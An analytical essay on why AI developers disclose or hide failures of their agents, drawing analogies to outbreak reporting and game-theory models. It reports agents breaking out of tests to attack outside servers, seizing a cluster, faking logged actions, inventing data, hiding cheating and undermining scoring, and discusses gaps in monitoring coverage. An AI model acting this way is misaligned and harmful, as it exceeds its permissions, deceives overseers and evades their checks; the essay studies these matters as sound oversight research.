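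In May, Google's Gemini models got onto the open internet and broke into three companies while the security firm Irregular was testing them. The test was apparently misconfigured, and Gemini reportedly took no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. The public learned of the incident in mid-September. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google waited nearly two months and disclosed it only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Until then, Google had been one of the few labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Its silence over the summer was not a sign that its models were safer.

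The UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 attack a real software project firsthand, because it was running the test. A government tester holds its own records and can publish without waiting for the developer. But it sees only the models it gets to test and only what they do in its own scenarios.

Employees see much more. They told Reuters about the pressure to keep quiet about the wiki, but did so anonymously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside evaluators.

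### The terms of METR's investigation

Invited investigators can see inside a lab without working there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the team METR sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, give an unusually full account of what their invitation included.

The team spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the number of agent records they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week that Forlini reported, but almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope.

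Shortly before the investigation, METR published a list, summarised by The Decoder, of what investigators of such incidents would need. The team got some of what was on the list.

| What METR said investigators need | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 records, most of them missing a small part |
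| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search the training data | Not included, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI withheld the research model because it had locked the model away after the attack, and it said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed the team to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The team says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions without the redaction being marked. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

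Wijk and colleagues also admit to a constraint that no contract imposed. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which judgement calls were affected. Their concern makes sense under the reporting rule, because a damaging report raises S for the next developer considering inviting someone in. WHO's investigators also needed China's permission to enter Guangdong, so investigators in both fields depend on their hosts.

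### Whether a failure has to leave the lab first

Most of these routes worked only after something had left the lab. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own servers, but not the notes that agents had been leaving one another inside OpenAI since 12 May, about two months before it caught them. Transluce's researchers and the people who studied the wiki relied entirely on what agents had done on the public internet. The companies that Gemini broke into were also outside Google and Irregular. But a journalist with a good source could in principle report a failure that had stayed inside the lab.

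METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, is the best evidence that outsiders can learn of internal failures earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they made up results or tried to hide what they had done. When an agent makes up an experimental result, there is no victim outside the company to complain. Outsiders learned of these incidents because the four developers voluntarily agreed to share them.

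Outsiders can see inside a lab before anything escapes, but so far they have needed either an invitation or an employee willing to talk. Disease is different because patients live among the public even when a government stops a doctor from speaking, whereas a company can keep a failing AI system on its own servers.

A failure is easiest to correct while it is still inside the lab, so outsiders' ignorance of it matters even though the failure has usually done them no harm yet.

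### What developers must disclose

The law could require labs to give information to outsiders they haven't invited in. The United States has no federal law specifically on dangerous behaviour by AI models. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing. The main rules that could apply come from a few US states, US securities regulators and the European Union.

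| Rule | Deadline | What has to be reported |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as in California |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Without undue delay | A "serious incident" with one of the most powerful general-purpose models |
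| US securities rules for public companies | Four business days | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors |

The short reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. New York and Illinois will require faster reports of the same narrow class of events.

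The European definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so the duty to report helped a regulator act even though it was unclear whether the duty applied.

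Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak, but most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no such information, so these laws didn't require companies to disclose them.

The securities rules leave a similar gap. They apply only to public companies, which have to disclose a cybersecurity incident only if they decide it matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. If an early sign of misalignment hasn't cost anyone money, a company could easily decide that it doesn't matter to investors.

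All these rules apply mainly to harm that has already happened, but a window opens with earlier signs. None of them would have covered the agents' first notes to one another. WHO's old regulations had a similar weakness, since they did not cover SARS. A bill in the US Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour itself, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover more early signs, but also many more false alarms.

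Two existing rules do cover models used inside the lab. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a developer uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither specifies what information developers should give. They propose that developers disclose, for example, how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

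Disclosures like these would show how likely a failure is to go unnoticed, though they wouldn't reveal any particular failure. Similarly, the number of hospitals and laboratories in a country shows how far to trust a lack of reported outbreaks there. Customers and regulators could then be more suspicious of the developers whose failures are most likely to go unnoticed.

### Outside auditors

Fischer and Presta report that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to controls and audits. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

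Malani and Laxminarayan show how audits could spread even without a legal requirement. Countries can't prove that they are safe, because a negative test is easy to fake, so trading partners treat every silent country as an average risk. Suppose WHO could audit a country and publish its true risk, and that audits were free. If five countries have risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, the average is 30, so the two safest gain by asking for an audit. Without them, the average rises to 40, and the country at 30 asks for one too. The average of the last two is 45, so the country at 40 also asks. Only the country at 50 stays out, and its trading partners can infer that it is the riskiest.

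For this to work with AI, an auditor would have to be able to tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one and be free to say so publicly. A certificate that every company gets would leave suspicion unchanged. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have more reason than METR had to worry about being invited back. Malani and Laxminarayan warn that better tests can lead countries to report less. For the same reason, better audits and better whistleblowing may lead companies to monitor and disclose less where nobody can enforce a duty to monitor and report.

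### A few labs with stored records

AI labs should arguably be easier to inspect than countries. There are nearly 200 countries, and an inspector who arrives late may find that the patients have recovered or died. No health ministry can go back and examine everyone who had a cough two months earlier. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their computers store much of what the agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in almost eight weeks after it happened because it still had the records.

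The reply is right about what is possible, but stored records help only if someone reads them. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not the tests that led to the attack. The Next Web reports that no automated monitoring caught the agents on the German wiki either.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents and 200 of them do something seriously wrong. Its monitor covers half of the agents, including 100 of the 200, and catches 80 of those. An auditor who reviews every alarm perfectly will still miss the other 120, which include 20 that the monitor failed to flag and 100 that it never covered.

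The auditor could do better by reading some unmonitored records at random. When 2 percent of those runs are bad, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. This strongly supports the reply, because one bad run may be enough to show that the monitoring has a gap. But random reading works only for common failures. Anthropic found seven runs belonging to serious incidents among about 481 million records. If each run was a single record, a random sample of a million records would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of including any of them.

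An auditor may also have to check whether the monitoring works where it is switched on. Charnock and colleagues mention that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had let the researcher try, which suggests that inspection can improve monitoring, even though gaps in monitoring also limit inspection.

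The records may be unreliable, partly because the AI agents under investigation may have tampered with them. Patients sometimes mislead their doctors too, but they don't usually write their own medical records. Most of the records Wijk and colleagues received had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. At least 7 percent contained actions that an agent had faked, though all the fakes the team found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted it. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. The AI agents that did much of the team's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the team isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied.

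Inspectors have only a few labs to check only as long as the most capable models stay on their developers' computers. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the records are scattered among those users, many of whom may keep none. Inspectors would then have to rely on victims and public traces again, and might not be able to tell whose agent they had found.

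## What rivals gain from a disclosure

Anything a developer or an inspector publishes about a failure can also help the developer's rivals. Customers may leave for a competitor. A detailed account may contain technical knowledge, such as how the developer trained the model, that speeds up a rival's work. It may also contain safety knowledge that helps the rival avoid the same failure. Losing customers or a technical lead harms the developer, but sharing safety knowledge may not, because a disaster at a rival could harm the developer too.

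In the baseline example, outside help is worth 300 to the reporter and the net penalty is 200, so it reports. Suppose the reporter is a developer that would also lose 150 to its rivals, 100 in customers and 50 in technical lead. The net penalty rises to 350, more than the help is worth, so the developer stays silent, as the country did when its sanctions rose to 400. But most of the extra 150 isn't a loss to the world, because a customer who moves to another company still gets the service.

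### Who gained from the American mad cow case

In December 2003 the US government announced the country's first case of mad cow disease, found in Washington State. Dozens of countries banned American beef, and US beef exports fell by about 80 percent the following year. Australia took over much of the business in Japan, which had been the largest foreign market for US beef. Australia's share of Japan's beef imports rose from about half to about nine-tenths. But Japan imported less beef overall, so Australia replaced only part of what the Americans had sold.

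Other exporters were badly placed to benefit. Canada had found its own case of mad cow disease in May 2003, and Japan did not accept fresh beef from Brazil because of foot-and-mouth disease. Japanese buyers turned to a country they believed was free of both diseases.

Malani and Laxminarayan's model has no rival exporters. It assumes that a country and its trading partners share the gains from trade equally, so a partner that stops buying loses as much as the country does and has a reason to keep its sanctions mild. A partner that can buy from another exporter, such as Australia, loses less and can impose a heavier ban. Competition therefore raises S, the penalty for reporting an outbreak, just as it raises the penalty for disclosing an AI failure.

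AI differs from beef in two other ways. A developer's rivals train similar models and can expect similar failures, whereas Australia had never found mad cow disease in its cattle. An account of what an AI agent did might also help a rival build a more capable one, while news of a sick cow doesn't help anyone raise cattle faster.

Indonesia set a partial precedent for withholding useful knowledge in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The precedent is only partial because vaccines reduce the danger from a disease, whereas a rival's more capable model may add to the danger from AI.

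### Why silence doesn't count as a confession

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a theory of why companies might reveal bad news even if nobody forces them to. If buyers know that each seller knows the quality of its product and could prove it at no cost, the sellers will disclose one after another, starting with the best, until only the worst is silent. They do so for the same reason that safer countries would ask for audits. If this worked for AI, developers with few incidents would publish complete records, and customers would assume the worst of the others.

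Companies have so far disclosed little about their AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies later revised their description of the risk to refer to the incident in only 1 percent of cases.

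Many of these incidents had little to do with misaligned agents. In one, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. The databases also rely heavily on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies kept secret. The share that companies report could therefore be even lower.

Several of the theory's conditions don't hold for developers. A developer can publish the incidents it has found, but it can't prove that there were no others. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents and missed one. A developer with a good record therefore has no convincing way to start the chain of disclosures.

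Customers also don't know whether a silent developer has anything to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty protects a company with bad news, because buyers can't tell it apart from companies that have no news. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two of the reported cases. At that rate even a perfect monitor would miss four out of five isolated incidents, so a developer may be silent because it didn't detect the failure.

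A company can also lose something by publishing, for instance because competitors can use the information. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Such a company publishes only news that is good enough to outweigh the loss. Buyers understand this, so they don't take silence as proof of the worst. In the reporting rule, all these failures keep R, the penalty on suspicion, low.

### Lost buyers and shared blame

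Rivals don't always gain when a company admits to a defect. In 2007 American companies recalled large numbers of toys, many because of lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that Christmas sales suffered for the kinds of toys involved, including toys from manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, exposed in 2015, also hurt other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that they sold about 105,000 fewer vehicles in the United States as a result. Some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen, but they lost more sales than they gained because the scandal damaged the reputation of German cars.

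The effect on rivals seems to depend on whether buyers blame the company or the kind of product. Buyers who read that OpenAI's agents attacked a stranger's servers may conclude that OpenAI is careless, or that AI agents are dangerous whoever makes them. If they blame OpenAI, they still have few alternatives, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

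Some experts expect shared blame. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who thinks developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the backlash that would follow. The 1979 accident at that American nuclear plant damaged confidence in the whole industry. Shared blame reduces what rivals gain from a disclosure, but it doesn't clearly favour openness, because it gives every developer a reason to want near misses to stay hidden as well as a reason to prevent accidents.

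### The disclosures of July to September 2026

OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models. This looks like the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom described. Once one developer admits a failure, customers start to wonder about the others.

The developer that mostly controls its own model gains only 20 from outside help, so it stays silent. A rival's admission could change both penalties. Customers would then suspect every developer, so R might rise from 50 to 140, and another admission would be less shocking, so S might fall from 250 to 150. The net penalty for reporting, S − R, would drop from 200 to 10, which is less than the gain of 20, so the developer would report.

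Safety knowledge could explain the sequence equally well. Other developers learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for. Anthropic published about a week after it began reviewing its records, so it may not have known about its own incidents until OpenAI's case prompted it to search. If so, it was not responding to a change in penalties, because it knew of no incidents to hide before July.

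The first disclosure in the chain was also involuntary, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The chain did not prompt Google to disclose, and it kept quiet until September even though three of its rivals had come forward by then.

The best evidence of voluntary disclosure came on 16 September, when OpenAI published six more cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, models left instructions for their future selves to hide their cheating. In another, a model searched public code for leaked credentials, then invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. One case was not entirely new, because it involved a message board like the one OpenAI had described in August.

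*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set itself deadlines. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were both of this kind, so the shorter deadlines probably would not have applied. The deadlines also don't cover the time before an employee flags a case. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, eleven months before OpenAI published it.

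Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework for disclosure and that OpenAI hoped to inform shared standards and regulations. The company that publishes first may also get more say in those standards.

The timing of OpenAI's disclosure suggests another motive. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind had expressed support. Other executives warned that a slowdown could entrench the leading labs (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). OpenAI argued in its announcement that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A company that wants everyone to slow down benefits from showing that failures are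 common, so the six reports are weaker evidence of whether a developer would disclose failures without that incentive.

### What disclosure cost

Investigations followed disclosure. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reported. The EU's AI Office also opened an investigation. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

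Only part of this belongs in S, which covers what a developer loses because it reported. Alabama is investigating an attack that Hugging Face had already announced. If OpenAI had kept quiet and someone else had traced the attack to it, the investigation might well have been harsher. The AI Office objected to how little OpenAI's report contained, which may encourage fuller reports. But developers may also learn from this that a report they were perhaps not obliged to make can start an investigation. The federal inquiry covers two competitors, so neither gains much advantage over the other.

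Direct legal liability was less of a threat than one might expect. Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not liable when their AI agents break into computers. The main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted on its own.

Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that scaling sanctions to the size of an outbreak when it is reported could reward early reporting. Investigators could likewise treat an AI developer more leniently for reporting unauthorised messages between agents than for reporting the attack that followed. They could not do this for the Hugging Face attack in 2026, because OpenAI did not tell them about the messages in May or June.

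Lost customers are harder to measure because the market is growing so fast. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. If a market quadruples and a developer's share falls from 40 to 30 percent, its revenue still triples. A developer's sales could therefore grow after a disclosure even if the disclosure drove customers to rivals. Comparing its monthly sales with those of a rival that had disclosed no failure would give better evidence, but such a rival was hard to find by the end of September.

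Share prices provide some indirect evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. An early warning may therefore reduce the later fall in share price. The reaction may also be smaller because companies warn mainly about risks that investors already expect.

OpenAI also lost time to its rivals when it paused part of its training and delayed Astra. But it would have needed time to repair its safeguards even if it had told nobody, so most of that delay resulted from the failure rather than the report.

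### A disaster that every developer would share

Australian exporters could profit from the American mad cow case without worrying much about their own herds. AI developers may have more to fear from a failure at a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. When the more advanced company's capabilities go beyond what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

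Each company's profits grow with its own capabilities, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the lower rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety research, their profits grow at only g × (α − β), but they avoid the risk. Keeping pace together is at least as profitable as racing together if

hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where the hazard is the yearly rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies race, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The companies then do better by holding back if the hazard is at least 10 percent a year. Even so, one of them might gain by breaking away while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is an equilibrium at low risk and restraint at high risk, while in between either can happen.

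These companies care only about their own profits, so they accept more risk than the public would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes between racing caused by ignoring harm to others and racing caused by the contest itself.

A developer that would be hurt by a rival's disaster benefits from warning the rival. Countries mostly lack this benefit, which adds to the developer's gain from reporting. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 150 to its rivals. Suppose it would also lose 1,000 if a rival had the same disaster, and a warning would cut the chance of that from 10 percent to 4 percent. The warning is then worth 60 to the developer. Its total gain from reporting is 360 and its net penalty is 350, so it reports. If it would lose only 500 from the rival's disaster, the warning is worth 30, the total gain is 330, and it stays silent.

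Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Companies could share safety knowledge this way without customers learning which company had the incident and leaving it. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because so few companies train frontier models that a rival could often guess who had filed a report.

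Shared safety knowledge would not by itself end a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies do.

### How far ahead a rival is

A report of a failure can also show how capable a model is. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Rivals who read this could learn what OpenAI's unreleased model was able to do, even if they didn't learn how to build one.

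*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how such knowledge could be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and μ and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing less safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At zero, the team doesn't care who wins, and at one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

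The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A disclosure moves the teams from the middle row towards the bottom one. When capability matters a great deal and the rivalry is fierce, this raises the danger from 33 to 42 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When capability matters less and the rivalry is milder, it lowers the danger from 78 to 67 percent, because a weak team takes large risks when it doesn't know its rival's position, and a team that can see it has a comfortable lead takes fewer.

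*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. When a small lead is less likely to decide the race, public knowledge is safer, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less.

In a game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A disclosure that reveals a large lead might therefore make other developers less careful, although a company risks far more than a player in an experiment.

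Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably. When companies can hide new capabilities until release, each can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond to what a rival does later. Real developers watch each other for years, as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Knowing a rival's position is therefore more useful if developers are trying to hold back together, and more dangerous if they are not.

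### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

In November 2026 Anthropic openly withheld evidence because of what its rivals might do with it. The evidence concerned the speed of AI research, not a misaligned agent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its work. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

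METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty was wide, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

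This reason is commercially convenient for Anthropic because it protects the company's lead, but it may also be sound. If rivals went faster, the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model would rise for everyone. METR's terms made the reason harder to abuse, because METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them without seeing the evidence.

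Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redaction can therefore make a report possible. In the example with a loss of 150 to rivals, removing the technical details would reduce the developer's loss by 50. Its net penalty would fall from 350 to 300, which equals its gain from outside help and is just low enough for it to report. However, other people may need those details to judge the danger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which bears directly on how much time remains to act.

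Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a less confrontational approach: giving the public the general findings and trusted technical bodies the details. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose, because developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. METR already acts much like one of these technical bodies, but it can't order a developer to change anything. A developer would have more reason to ask for legal protection before giving the same access to a regulator, which could order changes.

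## How the differences combine as a failure spreads

The differences between outbreaks and AI failures pull in opposite directions. A developer's control over its own model, for example, makes silence less harmful but also more likely. The balance changes as a failure spreads, and it helps to divide that spread into three stages:

1. An *internal* failure has affected only the lab where it arose. The first notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May are an example.
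2. An *escaped* failure acts on systems outside the lab, but the developer can still stop it by switching off its own model. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belong here.
3. A *self-sustaining* failure can continue without the developer, for instance because copies of the model run on computers that the developer doesn't know about. No publicly known incident of 2026 has clearly gone this far.

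These stages describe who can still stop a problem, while the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels describe how widely people have seen signs of it.

A failure can pass quickly from one stage to the next. OpenAI's agents reached the internet 14 days after the first note. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, reports in *'Warning shots' for AI* that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack in September but said the agents had carried out only "benign tasks".

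A failure can also outlast the agents that began it. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents that took control of an OpenAI cluster in July had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but they found keys that the agents behind it had left in a shared store. Stopping those earlier agents would not have removed the keys. The failure was not self-sustaining, though, because OpenAI was still running all the computers involved.

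### The reporting rule at each stage

The numbers below are illustrative. At every stage, the penalty for reporting is 250, a disaster would cause losses of 1,000 for the developer and 10,000 for the world, and the developer is certain that the failure is real.

| | Internal | Escaped | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without outside help | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of disaster with outside help | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
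| Developer's gain from help | 20 | 250 | 100 |
| Penalty on suspicion (R) | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| Net penalty for reporting (S − R) | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Choice under the rule | Stay silent | Report | Report, but late |
| Worldwide loss that help would prevent | 200 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

While the failure is internal, the developer can handle most of the danger itself and no outsider suspects anything, so the developer has almost no reason to report it. After an escape, outsiders can do much more. The owner of an attacked server can cancel stolen passwords, and other companies can check whether the same agents have accessed their systems. Victims have also started asking questions, which makes staying silent riskier for the developer.

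Once the failure is self-sustaining, the developer reports it mainly because suspicion has already done the developer most of the harm that an admission would. By then, outsiders may be unable to find every copy of the model. Even with their help, the expected worldwide loss is 5,000, compared with 1,500 if they had started helping just after the escape.

Less certain evidence widens the gap between the stages. The developer would still report an escaped failure if it were only 40 percent sure, and a self-sustaining one if it were 50 percent sure. For an internal failure, an alarm with a 14 percent chance of being right would reduce the gain from 20 to about 3.

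With these numbers, the developer stays silent only when its silence does the least harm. This isn't reassuring, because the harm isn't limited to the developer's own model.

### What other labs would learn

Suppose five other labs train similar models, and a warning about the internal failure would let each of them cut its own chance of disaster by 0.05. They gain more than the 0.02 that outside help offers the developer because the developer already knows about the problem and they don't. If a disaster at any of these labs would cost the world 10,000, the warning is worth

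5 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 2,500

None of this goes to the developer, so it still stays silent, and the world now loses 2,700 instead of 200 as a result. The other labs would also learn from a report after the escape, though by then some of them might have had the same failure.

Reporting would cost the developer 250 and gain it only 20, leaving it 230 worse off. The other labs could in principle cover this loss. If a disaster would cost each of them 1,000, the warning saves each one 50, so each of the five could pay the developer 46 and still come out 4 ahead. In practice, nobody can offer to pay for a warning without knowing that there is something to warn about.

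The labs could instead agree in advance to share internal failures. If each of the six labs had one such failure to report, each would lose 230 by reporting its own and gain 250 from hearing about the other five, leaving it only 20 better off. The agreement would also be easy to break, because a lab that listened but didn't report would keep the whole 250, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had anything to report. Fear of a disaster at another lab would be enough to change the developer's choice only if the developer lost at least 920 from each such disaster, almost as much as from its own.

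Labs learn from one another's failures. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. According to Platformer, Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us".

Both were responding to a failure that had already escaped. If OpenAI had described its agents' message board in late May, the warning would have come too late for the first of Anthropic's incidents, in April, but about two months before the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents also found and used what earlier agents had left behind. The institute might have checked for that behaviour. But it might also have dismissed the warning as a report of some odd notes in another organisation's software store, so the 0.05 could be too generous for a warning this early.

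### When the penalty changes

The penalty of 250 is a guess, and some results depend on it more than others. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that OpenAI's apology for the attack "doubles as an advertisement", because it presented the models as capable enough to break out of a test. If customers read it that way, the true penalty could be much smaller.

The penalty would have to fall from 250 to 20 before the developer reported an internal failure. The report of an escaped failure is also fairly secure, since the penalty would have to rise above 400 to prevent it. The late report of a self-sustaining failure is fragile, because a penalty above 300 would prevent it.

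An increase of that size is easy to imagine, because a company that admits it can no longer stop its own model would probably lose more than one that admits its agents left each other notes. Suppose the penalty is 100 for an internal failure, 250 for an escaped one and 400 for a self-sustaining one. The net penalties are 100, 100 and 200, and the developer reports only the escaped failure. It hides the internal one because nobody else knows about it, and the self-sustaining one because admitting it would be so damaging.

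So in this example, scaling the penalty to the size of the failure, as Laxminarayan and Malani suggested for outbreaks, would produce early reports only if the penalty for the smallest failures was close to zero.

Developers sometimes do report internal failures. Four shared such incidents with METR in the spring, and OpenAI published some in September. Either the penalty in those cases was very small or the companies expected a benefit that the rule leaves out, such as influence over future regulation. A developer that can choose which failures to publish can choose the least embarrassing ones. The calculation gives a reason to expect too few early reports, but it can't show that there will be none.

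### Why the Hugging Face attack might be the last warning

People who have followed the incidents disagree about whether anyone has made good use of them. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes critics who blame the companies' poor security. It also describes a wider fear that agents could break away and follow their own agenda.

Ajeya Cotra of the METR team takes the second possibility very seriously. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In the publicly known cases of cheating from about six months earlier, single agents had edited their tests or looked up answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring. Cotra felt this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover.

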